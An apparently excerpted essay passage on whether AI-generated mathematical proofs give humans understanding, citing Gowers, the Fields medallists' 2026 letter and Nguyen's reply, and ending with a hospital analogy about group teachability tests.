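In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove part of Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He found by experiment that if you start with the nth powers and keep taking differences between neighbours, you eventually get n! repeated forever. For example, the cubes 1, 8, 27 and 64 have differences of 7, 19 and 37, then 12 and 18, then 6, which is 3!. A machine-checked proof would have assured him that the rule always holds, but might not have given him any idea why.

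The letter in Gowers's title was a declaration that Tao (2026) announced on 11 September, signed by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. According to 信報財經新聞's *陶哲軒等25名菲爾茲獎得主發聲明 批AI公司正摧毀數學*, a Hong Kong news report, the declaration describes solving problems as a means of reaching conceptual understanding. After a major problem is solved, mathematicians normally spend years working the new ideas into textbooks for students. The signatories argue that ideas produced by AI will never truly come alive unless people digest them in this way.

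Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that mathematicians already accept results that no individual can fully absorb. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages written over decades. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but expects it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces.

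Formal checking would not help the hospital, because nobody can define a correct discharge decision as precisely as a theorem can be stated. The hospital still needs someone who can tell when the heart-rate pattern is misleading. That knowledge could be split across a group, with one person who knows the pattern and another who knows the drugs. A teachability test could examine the group together on cases that neither person could judge alone.
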